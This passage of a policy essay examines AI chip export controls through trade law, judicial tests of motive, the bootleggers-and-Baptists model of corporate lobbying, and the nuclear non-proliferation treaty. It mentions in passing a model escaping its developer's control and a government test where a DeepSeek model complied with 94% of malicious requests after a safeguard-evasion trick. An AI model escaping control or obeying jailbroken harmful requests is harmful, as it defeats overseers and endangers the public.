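The 2014 case about China's rare earths is the closest precedent for export controls. Rare earths are metals that manufacturers need for magnets, batteries and electronics, and China mined most of the world's supply. When China limited exports with quotas and taxes, the United States, the European Union and Japan complained. China replied that the quotas conserved a finite resource and that mining it caused pollution.

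Trade law allows a state to limit exports to conserve an exhaustible resource, but only if it also restricts production or consumption at home. A tonne of metal used in a Chinese factory depletes the resource as much as a tonne used in a Japanese one, so a state that wanted to conserve it would care about both. China's limits on mining affected Chinese and foreign buyers alike, but its export quotas placed a further burden on foreign buyers only. The panel concluded that the quotas served industrial policy by securing supplies for Chinese manufacturers. The Appellate Body agreed that the quotas weren't justified. It said that a state must impose real restrictions at home, though it needn't share the burden exactly equally. China abolished the quotas soon afterwards.

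The lack of a restriction on domestic users was enough to defeat China's conservation defence. The defence would have failed even if Chinese officials had sincerely wanted to protect the environment, so no one had to prove what they privately thought.

A state defending a chip control on safety grounds would more likely cite the exception for measures needed to protect human life or health. That exception doesn't require limits at home, but a state may not use it to discriminate arbitrarily or to disguise a restriction on trade, so a panel could still ask what the state requires of its own companies. The comparison with metals is imperfect, because a government can inspect and prosecute chip users at home more easily than users abroad. Domestic safety rules might therefore justify looser access to chips at home. The January 2026 rule's priority for American orders would be much harder to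 explain on safety grounds, because it secures supplies for domestic buyers, as China's quotas did.

### The security exception

States can avoid much of this scrutiny by invoking national security. Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main treaty on trade in goods, lets a member take any action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in certain circumstances. These include trade in arms or in other goods that directly or indirectly supply a military, and war "or other emergency in international relations".

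For decades nobody knew whether a state could simply declare that it met these conditions. *Russia – Traffic in Transit* (2019) was the first WTO ruling on the point. Russia had restricted Ukrainian goods crossing its territory to Kazakhstan and other countries. It argued that a panel had no power to review a decision about its own security. The United States, a third party in the case, also argued that panels should not judge such decisions.

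The panel disagreed. It held that whether an emergency exists is a question of fact, and that ordinary political or economic quarrels don't qualify. A state may generally decide for itself what its essential security interests are, but it must do so in good faith, so it can't relabel a commercial interest as a security interest to escape its obligations. It must describe the interest clearly enough for others to see that it is genuine, and more clearly the further the situation is from armed conflict. The measure must also have a plausible connection to the interest. This requirement is weak, since the panel would reject only measures that could not plausibly protect the interest. Russia won because its conflict with Ukraine was plainly an emergency.

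The exception fits some reasons for chip controls better than others. Denying chips to the Chinese military fits best, because of the clause on military supplies. Technological leadership looks like the sort of interest a state might relabel as security. Preventing criminals from designing a pathogen is a weighty aim, but criminals aren't a military, and the danger they pose isn't obviously an emergency in international relations. A government that truly feared a pandemic might therefore do better in court by citing military threats, much as Heller found with wars of rescue.

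Lawyers also disagree about how far economic policy can count as security. Kim (2025) examines the CHIPS Act, which the United States justified as a national security law. Under the act, it is spending $53 billion to bring chip manufacturing home. Other governments responded with their own subsidies, in a contest worth $380 billion. If all of this counts as security, the rule against relabelling commercial interests as security interests will prohibit very little.

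### China's complaint about chip controls

China complained to the WTO in December 2022, two months after the first large chip rule (dispute DS615). Its main claims, as Jaffe (2026) describes them in *Export Controls Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade*, are that the controls treat China worse than other members and unlawfully limit the quantity of exports. According to *WTO 安全例外条款解释与适用研究*, a Chinese law article on how to interpret the security exception, China answers the expected defence by arguing that the controls have political and economic motives, disguise a trade restriction and serve to preserve American leadership in science, technology, engineering and manufacturing. That list matches the words of the American statute, so the sentence BIS can rely on in an American court is also China's best evidence at the WTO.

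*China starts WTO dispute against U.S. chip export curbs* (2022) reports that the United States responded to China's complaint by saying the WTO was the wrong forum for national security questions. Within two weeks of the complaint, WTO panels ruled against the United States in disputes about metal tariffs and about origin labels on goods from Hong Kong. CGTN (2022), a Chinese state broadcaster, reports that the United States had failed to show an emergency in international relations in either case. It also reports that an American trade spokesman rejected the panels' power to review such matters and said the United States would not remove the measures.

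The dispute over chips has not moved far. WTO disputes begin with consultations, or talks between the two sides. When Taiwan asked to join these, the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) repeated that national security is not a matter for WTO dispute settlement. According to the Taipei Times (2023), it let Taiwan join in February 2023 and turned Russia away. China later revised and added to its complaint, and the case is still on USTR's list of disputes. No panel appears to have ruled on it, and Jaffe's April 2026 article starts from China's request for consultations.

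China might gain little even if it won. The United States has blocked new appointments to the Appellate Body, which has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019. A losing state can still appeal, and the ruling against it then never becomes binding. The United States appealed after both of its defeats in December 2022.

Malaysia could also challenge the November rule's licence requirement, which applies to five countries but not their neighbours. The United States would have to rely on the risk of diversion to China, because it has no emergency in its relations with Malaysia. A win for Malaysia would not by itself change the rule, but it would be harder to dismiss as a rival's move.

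### One chip rule under every test

Verstein compares the thresholds by giving each motive a strength, where 1 is just enough to make someone act. Two motives of 0.6 can then produce an action that neither would have produced alone. The numbers aren't meant as literal measurements of anyone's mind.

A hypothetical state, Cedar, restricts chip rentals, much as the November rule does, and says only that it wants to prevent catastrophic misuse. Its officials also want market share, which the law in this example treats as an improper purpose. In one version, safety has a strength of 1.2 and market share 1.5, so market share matters more, but either motive alone would have been enough to produce the restriction. In the other, safety has a strength of 0.8 and market share 0.5, so safety matters more but wouldn't have been enough alone.

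| Test | Safety 1.2, market share 1.5 | Safety 0.8, market share 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Any improper purpose | Fails | Fails |
| But-for cause | Passes | Fails |
| Predominant purpose | Fails | Passes |
| Sole purpose | Passes | Passes |
| Contrived reason, as in the census case | Passes | Passes |
| Design and effect, as in trade law | Depends on Cedar's rules at home | The same |
| Security exception | Doubtful without a military link or an emergency | The same |

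The any-motive and sole-motive rules are of little use for AI controls. Governments nearly always want some advantage from such controls, so the any-motive rule would reject almost all of them, while the sole-motive rule would allow any control motivated even slightly by sincere safety concerns.

The two middle tests give opposite results, and both have merit. An operator who wants to know whether the officials' desire for market share made him worse off should prefer the but-for test. He would have needed a licence anyway in the first version, but in the second he wouldn't have needed one if officials hadn't also wanted market share. Someone deciding whether to trust Cedar with the rule for the next ten years should care more about the predominant purpose, because officials will probably follow it when they use their discretion.

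A panel applying the trade tests would reach the same verdict on both versions, because Cedar's text and conduct are the same in both. Brinkmann would approve of this result, but it means panels could uphold a well-designed rule without noticing that the people who run it are waiting for a chance to abuse it.

### Why judges are wary of motives

A hidden purpose is hard to prove, and searching for one creates its own problems. The census case produced more than 12,000 pages of internal documents. The Supreme Court has long treated questioning officials about their motives as a serious intrusion by one branch of government into another. Justice Clarence Thomas, dissenting in the census case, warned that opponents of any policy can easily allege bad motives and that courts could sink into an "endless morass" of such disputes. His warning applies particularly to chip controls, because critics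 of every large rule have been able to quote an official talking about leadership.

A second worry is that a successful challenge may achieve nothing, because the government can adopt the same measure again and give better reasons. The Supreme Court relied partly on this argument in 1971, when it refused to strike down the decision of Jackson, Mississippi, to close its public swimming pools after a court had ordered the city to desegregate them. If a court struck down a chip rule, BIS could reissue it within weeks and avoid mentioning market share in its speeches.

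Re-enacting a rule isn't always so easy, though. SCOTUSblog noted after the census ruling that the government was free to try again but had said it needed to finalise the form within days. The government ran out of time, and the 2020 census didn't include a citizenship question. Export rules have no such deadline, but sending one back still gives officials who doubted it another chance to object and gives critics a new explanation to check. If the second set of officials does act for better reasons, it is hard to see why anyone should want the rule to fail.

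Judges defer to the government most on security, the area they know least about. In the TikTok case, the justices gave substantial respect to the government's judgment about what China might do. In the travel ban case, the majority asked only whether the policy could reasonably be explained by something other than hostility to Muslims, which is close to a sole-motive test. There is a sensible reason for this deference, since judges cannot test how much a model would help someone build a pathogen, and a mistake could be catastrophic.

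As a result, governments get the least scrutiny when they give reasons that outsiders are least able to check. Judges could reduce this problem without second-guessing the secret evidence by accepting the government's estimate of the danger and asking it to justify the parts of the rule that the danger doesn't explain. For example, they could ask why the November rule's licence requirement for Malaysia exempts American companies, a question that doesn't require a security clearance.

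## When companies and safety advocates want the same rule

Somebody usually gains from a clause like that exemption, and people who expect to gain from a rule often campaign for it alongside people who don't expect to. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), the economist Bruce Yandle named such alliances after two groups that supported laws closing American bars on Sundays. Baptists thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, had no competition while the bars were closed.

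### How the alliance works

In 1976 Yandle joined a government council that reviewed proposed regulations, expecting to teach the regulators some economics. Many already knew it. More surprisingly, some companies feared he would abolish costly rules that applied to them. He concluded that businesses often want protection from competition or new technology, and that a carefully written regulation can provide it while citizens believe the rule serves only the public.

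In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), Yandle explains that the Baptists make the moral case in public while the bootleggers quietly spend some of their expected profits on politics. He thinks neither would succeed alone. Politicians like the combination because they can appeal to values that voters share while businesses help pay for their election campaigns. Officials like it too if the rule is simple, since closing every bar takes less judgment than deciding which ones cause trouble.

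The details of a rule tend to favour the bootleggers, who care more about them. Bootleggers wanted to ban only Sunday sales by their legal competitors, though Baptists might have been glad to ban Sunday drinking as well. Yandle's best example is a 1977 law that made new coal-fired power plants install expensive scrubbers to clean their smoke, even if they burned low-sulphur coal. Most environmental groups celebrated, and so did producers of high-sulphur coal in the eastern United States, because power companies now had less reason to switch to cleaner coal from the West.

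A company can also profit from a rule that achieves its purpose. In the early 1990s, courts and agencies closed more than five million acres of federal forest to logging in order to protect the northern spotted owl. Weyerhaeuser, a timber company that had employed biologists to search for owl habitat on other people's land, had to restrict logging on 320,000 acres of its own. But the price of lumber soared, and the company's quarterly earnings rose by 81%.

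None of this requires *regulatory capture*, in which an industry gains control of the agency that regulates it. The officials who protected the owl may have cared only about owls. It doesn't require bad faith either. Yandle writes that bootleggers are simply in it for the money, but a bootlegger who was also a devout Baptist would have lobbied for the same law and made the same profit.

The moral argument for a rule can change while the alliance behind it survives. *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018), a later review by an economist who had worked for several administrations, found that the arguments that succeed vary greatly from one administration to the next. The chip rules fit this finding. The Biden administration defended them partly by warning of misuse, while the Trump administration defended them mainly as a way to stay ahead.

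### Who wants chip controls and who opposes them

Safety organisations come closest to being Baptists, because they sell no models and gain no customers when a Chinese developer falls behind. Security hawks, who see China mainly as a military threat, offer a different moral case for the same controls. American AI developers have the clearest commercial reason to support the controls because they compete with Chinese developers, while chip sellers have the clearest reason to oppose them.

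These groups overlap. Tarun Chhabra coordinated technology policy on President Biden's National Security Council before he joined Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. In testimony to the Senate, Chhabra (2025) said that China was investing heavily in energy, talent and computing power, but meaningfully lagged only in the last. He might have made the same argument in government, but his employer now benefits if senators accept it.

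In its May 2026 policy paper *2028*, Anthropic asked the government to stop chip smuggling, cut off Chinese developers' access to foreign data centres and tighten limits on chipmaking equipment. It estimated that acting on both computing power and distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. BIS restricted the use of foreign data centres six months later, though that doesn't show that Anthropic's request had any effect.

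On safety, the paper argues that companies in a close race feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and that Chinese developers take fewer precautions. Anthropic reports that only three of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. It also cites a US government test in which a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, compared with 8% for American models.

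The commercial benefits are just as easy to find. Anthropic hopes for a future in which the world economy runs on American AI and Chinese companies compete for customers only in a small group of autocracies. It also asks the government to promote exports of American AI, which would bring Anthropic business whether or not the exports made anyone safer.

At Davos in January 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared selling American chips to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea (Harvey, *Anthropic CEO*, 2026). According to TBPN Digest's *Dario Amodei at Davos* (2026), he also said that Anthropic had almost never lost a business customer to a Chinese rival. If so, export controls win Anthropic few customers directly, though they may still protect the technical lead that attracts its customers.

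Nvidia has argued the opposite. When the Biden administration issued the Diffusion Rule in January 2025, Ned Finkle, an Nvidia vice president, wrote on the company's website that the rule would weaken American competitiveness and do nothing for American security. He added that it would cover technology already common in gaming computers. In May 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the chip controls a failure and said the company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from nearly 95% to 50%.

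Huang's complaint is partly about safety, since a control that only pushes China to make its own chips won't protect anyone for long. Anthropic replies with an estimate that Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Nvidia and Anthropic both have a lot of money at stake, but outsiders can check the estimate.

American developers also buy chips, which gives them another reason to want fewer sold to China. In late 2025 some senators proposed the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chip sellers offer their products to American customers before Chinese ones. The Wall Street Journal reported that Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business, both large buyers of Nvidia's chips, supported it. Nvidia said the bill addressed a nonexistent problem. Congress didn't pass it, but BIS put a similar priority for American orders into its January 2026 rule. A company waiting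 for chips would have had a much stronger reason to ask for that priority than a safety organisation would.

### A law that would bind Anthropic

An AI developer gives up very little by supporting chip controls, so its support is weak evidence of how much it cares about safety. Whether it supports a law that restricts its own models is a better test, just as support for a ban on Sunday drinking, rather than Sunday sales, would have been a better test of the bootleggers' motives.

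On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, describes its terms. The bill would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The harm would have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model that had escaped its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to prove its case in federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model.

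Critics compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) called the draft much weaker and argued that it might make a dangerous model harder to stop than under current law. To him, it read as though business interests had won. The draft also set no standards for the independent evaluators who would check models. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, warned that evaluators would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price.

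Anthropic had itself warned about this in June. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that the company's policy framework proposed a system for rating and assigning evaluators, so that developers couldn't shop around for a lenient one. The draft bill's most disputed feature is that it would override state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic had written that Congress should override state laws only if the federal law was at least as strong as the company's framework. By that standard, a bill without the safeguards for evaluators shouldn't override state laws.

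Anthropic told lawmakers that its draft bill's wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and would be rewritten. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's work with the federal government, explained that congressional offices had asked to see its framework as a bill, and that the draft left out some things the company wanted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replies that people read a circulating bill as a request, so the company was telling Congress what it would settle for.

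The draft is fair evidence that safety and commercial aims can diverge when safety rules would burden Anthropic. Other explanations are possible. The thresholds for blocking a model resemble those in California's laws, and a company that sincerely wanted regulation might prefer a weak law that passes to a strong one that fails. But this last explanation is less convincing when a stronger bill already has sponsors from both parties.

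Anthropic has also taken positions that are harder to explain by self-interest. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports that the companies disagreed over a Massachusetts proposal to make large developers hire independent evaluators every four months. In November, a month after the leak, Amodei's (2026) *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed a federal law with compulsory audits, evaluators working inside companies and limits on how fast AI could improve itself. Terry's (2026) *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* reports that these proposals were received coolly outside Anthropic. They would be easier to judge as evidence of Anthropic's motives if the company put them into a new bill and lobbied for it.

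### The November statement

The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation, released *The MisAnthropic Statement* on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic launched its initial public offering. The statement's signatories accuse Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first, using its reputation for safety to attract investors, and lobbying for "self-serving regulation". They conclude that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company". Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, reports that the organisers cited Anthropic's decision in February to drop its commitments to pause unilaterally.

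In *AISN #86*, the Center's newsletter, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) counted more than 1,000 signatories within a week. They also reported that the offering raised over $81 billion and valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion. With that much money involved, investors and the public have good reason to ask whether the reputation is deserved.

The signatories are themselves an alliance of the kind Yandle described. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) calls them a rare coalition. They include Nate Soares, who runs an institute that has long warned that superintelligence could wipe out humanity, and Guillaume Verdon, known online as Beff Jezos for arguing that AI should advance as fast as possible. Two other signatories are Igor Babuschkin, who co-founded Anthropic's competitor xAI, and Thomas Wolf, who co-founded Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform that could lose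 business if governments restricted open models. Some of the signatories may therefore gain if people think less of Anthropic, but that doesn't make their accusation false.

The statement doesn't mention chip controls, so it isn't evidence that safety organisations have turned against them. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center, co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which urged governments to track advanced chips and keep them away from rogue actors. A person can, without contradiction, support a control and distrust a company that lobbies for it.

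Still, the accusation matters to Anthropic's argument that a secure lead would let American companies be more careful. If the signatories are right, Anthropic would use the lead to race ahead, and chip controls wouldn't prevent that.

Amodei (2026) had partly addressed this worry two months earlier in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called on companies to slow the rate at which they improve their models. He wrote that a coordinated slowdown could happen without companies losing their commercial advantage or the United States losing its lead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that the race is dangerous but asks whether the industry should police itself, and points out that Anthropic is winning. A slowdown would help the leader if it kept every company in its current position, but would hurt the leader if it limited only the most capable models and let others catch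 up. Amodei's general call for a slower pace is compatible with either kind of slowdown, so Anthropic's interest in it depends on how a law would set the limit.

### Using safety to avoid regulation

Critics also accuse AI companies of using the language of safety to escape regulation. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds that OpenAI's proposed framework for governing advanced AI specifies how federal law would override state law in far more detail than how to measure danger, where to set the thresholds or who would do the assessments. If Congress passed such a framework, state laws could lose their force immediately, while the federal tests meant to replace them might take years to develop.

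Yandle noticed a similar preference in environmental law. Companies that sell nationwide prefer a single federal statute because it can protect established producers everywhere, whereas judges in ordinary pollution cases are unpredictable and might shut a factory down. Environmental groups like a federal statute because they can lobby one legislature instead of fifty. An AI developer and a safety organisation could likewise agree that Congress should act, and the developer could then get a weaker law than some states already had.

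Amodei complains that people accuse Anthropic of regulatory capture because it supports regulation, while Hashim thinks the company's leaked bill could prevent stronger regulation later. Both charges could be true, because a company can want strict rules for its competitors and loose ones for itself. But critics need to specify which rule they think has which effect. Chip controls limit Anthropic's Chinese rivals, while the bill would have limited the American government's power over Anthropic.

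Fear of China can also serve as an argument against regulation at home. Anthropic warned in its May paper that in a close race governments may hesitate to regulate AI for fear of falling behind. If so, a secure lead would remove that reason to hesitate. People who supported chip controls on this ground could therefore expect American developers to accept stricter rules once the controls had secured that lead, or to give a different reason for objecting.

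### What follows from the fact that a company profits

A chip control can be justified even if American companies profit from it, though critics sometimes treat the profit as proof that it isn't. Weyerhaeuser profited when logging limits meant to protect the spotted owl raised timber prices, but its profits weren't evidence that the owls didn't need the forest. Almost any decision about chips makes some company richer. Nvidia profits when the government removes a control and lets it sell more chips, so the critics' argument would count against removing controls too.

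A more careful critic could say that a rule's success in Washington is poor evidence that the rule is good. Yandle assumes only that a regulation is worth at least as much to its supporters as they spent to get it, not that it is worth its total cost, some of which falls on other people. Chip controls impose costs on data centre operators in Malaysia and users in Brazil, who had little part in the political bargain. Even if American developers and safety organisations both want a control, it may not be worth what those people lose.

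The model is most useful for examining the rule's individual clauses. Yandle suggests looking for terms that are stricter for newcomers than for established producers. The November rule's exemption for American companies resembles such a term. American cloud companies have a reason to lobby for keeping the exemption whether or not it reduces diversion.

The threshold for needing a licence does not depend on how carefully a customer guards its models. BIS could offer easier terms to Chinese developers that let independent inspectors test their safeguards. Someone worried only about criminals misusing a poorly guarded model should welcome that change. A security hawk might reject it because safeguards against criminals wouldn't stop the Chinese military, and an American competitor might reject it because the Chinese developers would catch up. These reactions would help show whose purpose the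 current threshold serves.

Enforcement may be the hardest part for the alliance itself to correct. Yandle observes that bootleggers can rely on Baptists to watch for violations. American developers and safety organisations both have reason to report smuggled chips, but neither has much reason to complain when BIS refuses a licence to a harmless customer. Yandle also warns that rules of this kind are hard to reform because their supporters have already paid for them. New information or technology can break up the alliance. For example, if a published review showed that a control no longer reduced the danger, the safety organisations might withdraw their support, leaving the companies to defend it alone.

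The Commerce Department would have to convince a federal judge under the leaked bill that an American model posed a foreseeable and imminent danger before it could stop the model's release. But the November rule already lets the department keep a Malaysian data-centre operator waiting for chips without showing that any customer would use them to build a dangerous model. Anthropic, which drafted the bill, had asked the government to restrict Chinese developers' use of data centres like that operator's.

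## The double-standard charge and the nuclear precedent

Officials can hold up the Malaysian operator's chips much more easily than they could stop an American company's model under the leaked bill, and he could fairly call that a double standard. Diplomats have argued since the 1960s about a double standard with much higher stakes. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) lets five states keep nuclear weapons and bars every other member from having them.

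### What each side promised

The treaty text in UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China had all done so, China last, in October 1964. India first tested a device in 1974, so it could join only by giving up nuclear weapons.

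The five may not hand nuclear weapons to anyone or help others to make them. The other members may not make or acquire them, and must open their civilian nuclear facilities to inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). They get two things in return. Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits members to share equipment and knowledge for it. Article VI commits all members, including the five, to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race "at an early date" and on nuclear disarmament.

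These promises differ greatly in precision. A state without nuclear weapons violates its promise as soon as it builds one, whereas the five nuclear-weapon states promised only to negotiate, with no deadline. They can also block any amendment. But joining was voluntary, and a member may leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk. The treaty took effect in 1970, and 191 states now belong to it, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). In 1995 the members extended it indefinitely.

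### Unequal, broken or hypocritical

Imagine a sailing club that lets only its founders smoke in its wooden boathouse. The founders promised years ago to work towards giving up, and they haven't. One of them, while smoking, tells a new member to put his cigarette out. The new member could object that the rule is unequal, that the founders have broken their side of it, or that this founder has no standing to tell him off. One of these complaints can be valid when another isn't. The rule would still be unequal if the founders were honestly trying to give up, and a founder who had quit could enforce it without hypocrisy.

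Critics of the NPT often make all three complaints at once. Jaswant Singh, an adviser to India's prime minister, did so in *Against Nuclear Apartheid* (1998), a few months after India tested five nuclear devices. He objected that the treaty divided states arbitrarily. If deterrence worked in the West, he asked, why wouldn't it work in India? He also thought the five recognised nuclear states had betrayed the aim of disarmament, since they were modernising their arsenals and the treaty's 1995 extension had made those arsenals permanent. He accused China of passing nuclear technology to Pakistan, which would breach the treaty, and the United States of tolerating it. And he resented being lectured about restraint by states that had carried out more than 2,000 tests.

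India had never joined the treaty, so it broke no promise by testing. Singh said India would accept either universal disarmament or equal security for all. An essay in Himal Southasian, a South Asian magazine, argued that such principles did not explain the tests, since India was more secure than it had been ten years earlier and had long called nuclear deterrence "abhorrent". If that is right, Singh's complaint was partly a pretext, but it could still be sound. Tannenwald, in *Justice and Fairness in the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, observes that states with no interest in building a bomb regularly make the same complaint.

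Many of those states supported the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which 122 governments voted to adopt in 2017. The treaty bans the weapons for every country. Its supporters share Singh's objection to an unequal rule but reject his remedy, because they want no country to have nuclear weapons. None of the nuclear-armed states took part in the negotiations.

### When an unequal rule serves the people it restricts

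The American political scientist Joseph Nye defended the treaty in a 1985 essay, *NPT: The Logic of Inequality*, and again in a column that the Taipei Times printed in 2005. In the column he argues that most states stay in the treaty out of self-interest, since they would be less safe if more states had the bomb, and inspections reassure them about their neighbours. When another government builds a bomb, accidents become more likely, terrorists have more places to steal from, and rivals may follow. Nye thinks other people are entitled to refuse these risks even if that government is willing to run them.

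Verdier models how restricted states can gain in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime*. He treats proliferation as many prisoner's dilemmas between local rivals. In each pair, both states would prefer that neither armed, but each does better by arming, whatever the other does. A superpower can change these incentives by threatening or rewarding them both. The rivals are then better off even if the superpower keeps all its own warheads.

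Nye doesn't think this entitles the five to do as they like. He imagines that impartial people would accept unequal possession only if the weapons were for self-defence and their owners took special care to avoid using them. The owners would also have to use their arsenals to protect the independence of all states rather than to build empires, and reduce them as political conditions allowed. In 2005 he judged that the treaty came close to meeting these conditions.

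Tannenwald sets a stricter condition. She agrees that states can accept an unequal rule if it has a principled basis, but she thinks the basis in this case is that the inequality is temporary, so disarmament can be distant but must stay on the agenda. She argues that the NPT was supposed to transform the world and that non-nuclear states now see it as a way of managing the status quo for the benefit of the five nuclear states. For example, the IAEA checks that non-nuclear states stay non-nuclear through compulsory inspections, but inspections of the five are voluntary and no institution monitors disarmament.

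Nye and Tannenwald disagree about what the restricted states are owed. For Nye, the benefit of fewer bombs is enough, so an inequality could last for as long as it keeps people safer. For Tannenwald, the restricted states also accepted the rule in exchange for an eventual end to it, so they have a grievance even while it protects them. Tannenwald's view fits the treaty's wording better, since the five nuclear-weapon states made a promise in Article VI. Nye's view is more useful where nobody has promised anything, as with AI.

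The treaty also had less noble origins than either view might suggest. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015), combine the familiar explanations of the treaty as a cartel of the superpowers and as a bargain with everybody else. On their account, the United States and the Soviet Union had to collude to force some states to comply, but this was feasible only because most states complied willingly. Elisabeth Roehrlich, reviewing the article in *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux and Macdonald, 2017), explains that Coe and Vaynman chose the word "collusion" because the superpowers reached their understanding in private and at the expense of certain states. Until well into the 1960s, each superpower saw advantages in letting some of its own clients get the bomb.

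Another reviewer, Leopoldo Nuti, thinks Coe and Vaynman pay too little attention to the rest of the Cold War, especially to Soviet fear of a nuclear West Germany. He cites a Soviet diplomat who said the treaty was aimed at West Germany, and that an Indian or Pakistani bomb wouldn't cause serious international tension. When India tested a device in 1974, the Soviet Union held back from criticising it.

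Coe and Vaynman nevertheless conclude that the treaty and its enforcement substantially reduced the spread of nuclear weapons. If so, a rule with self-interested sponsors made most people safer, including many in the states it restricted. The sponsors' self-interest showed mainly in the exceptions they made. After about thirty years of refusing nuclear trade with states outside the treaty, the United States agreed in 2005 to trade with India, which kept its weapons. Tannenwald writes that the United States did so largely to gain customers for its nuclear industry and closer ties with India. Other supplier countries approved an exemption for India in 2008. Pakistan asked for the same treatment, didn't get it, and cited India's exemption as a reason to block talks on a treaty to end the production of material for nuclear bombs.

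### Whether the example set by nuclear states matters

Apart from the moral question, officials who want to keep their own nuclear weapons face the practical question of whether breaking their side of the bargain would lead others to do less to stop the bomb from spreading.

Knopf's *Nuclear Disarmament and Nonproliferation* (2012) compared the arguments for and against a link between disarmament and nonproliferation, but did not test it statistically. He summarised the results in the Belfer Center's *Bolstering Nonproliferation through Disarmament Progress* (2013). A link could operate through states' security, bargaining within the treaty, moral norms, domestic politics or leaders' psychology. It could be direct, if the behaviour of the five nuclear-weapon states leads another state to build a bomb, or indirect, if states that would never build one become so resentful that they stop helping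 to restrain others.

Sceptics say that governments worry about regional rivals, not the five recognised nuclear powers. Knopf replies that the regional rival is sometimes one of the five, as China is for India. He infers that the sceptics are right about some states and wrong about others, so some link between disarmament and non-proliferation probably exists. He thinks the link comes most strongly from fairness, because people react strongly when someone breaks a bargain and then asks them for more. But he expects the effect to be modest. He also notes that allies that rely on American weapons for protection might want their own if the American arsenal shrank, though he thinks consultation could prevent this.

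Using data on the size of the American arsenal from 1945 to 2011, Kroenig (2016) argues in *US nuclear weapons and non-proliferation* that security, economic and political considerations drive other states' decisions about proliferation, and that the American nuclear posture explains little or nothing after accounting for them. The Wilson Quarterly (2014) reports a simpler version of his case, that the United States has been cutting its nuclear forces since the 1960s with no sign that this has slowed proliferation, and that states agreed to the NPT when American nuclear strength was near its peak. Christopher Ford, a former American official, similarly argues in New Paradigms Forum's *Disarmament Versus Nonproliferation?* that proliferation problems grew worse over two decades in which the superpowers sharply reduced their arsenals.

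Knopf and Kroenig could both be right, since they are largely measuring different things. Knopf says that non-nuclear states care less about the number of warheads than about signs that the five nuclear-weapon states mean to keep some forever. An arsenal can shrink by thousands of warheads while everyone still expects it to exist in a hundred years. Ratifying the ban on nuclear tests would be a strong signal to the contrary, but the US Senate has not done it. Kroenig's data are also unavoidably limited, because every other state faces the same American arsenal in any given year. His 67 years of data therefore provide at most 67 values for the size of that arsenal, and much else changed over that time. There has been little chance to test Knopf's claim, because the five have given so few of the signals he describes.

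Both can also accept that a good example is unlikely to sway the states most determined to get the bomb. In 2009 a bipartisan American commission, quoted by Reif (2013), doubted that American cuts would influence North Korea or Iran, but thought other countries might give less support if the five took no further steps. Tannenwald reports that this has already happened, with countries that support the treaty refusing stricter inspections, tighter terms for leaving and shared arrangements for nuclear fuel. She thinks most of them refused because they considered the extra duties unfair, though she allows that security and commercial interests played a part. South Korea, for example, called limits on its nuclear industry unfair and also wanted to sell nuclear technology abroad.

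### The review conference of 2026

NPT members review the treaty roughly every five years. Their latest conference ended in New York on 22 May 2026 without an agreed document, the third in a row to do so. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) identifies the main obstacle as a sentence stating that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. The United States insisted on the sentence, but Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on Iranian nuclear facilities, which had been under IAEA safeguards.

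Mark Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, blames a deadlock over this one regional issue. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also blames the five for resisting serious talks on disarmament. The drafts partly support Chatham House's view. The five disagreed about a great deal, but Flatoff and Kimball report that those states worked together to remove specific commitments. The United Nations account lists some of the language that was dropped or weakened, including the urgency of disarmament, criticism of states modernising their arsenals, and the principle that extending the treaty indefinitely doesn't entitle anyone to keep nuclear weapons indefinitely.

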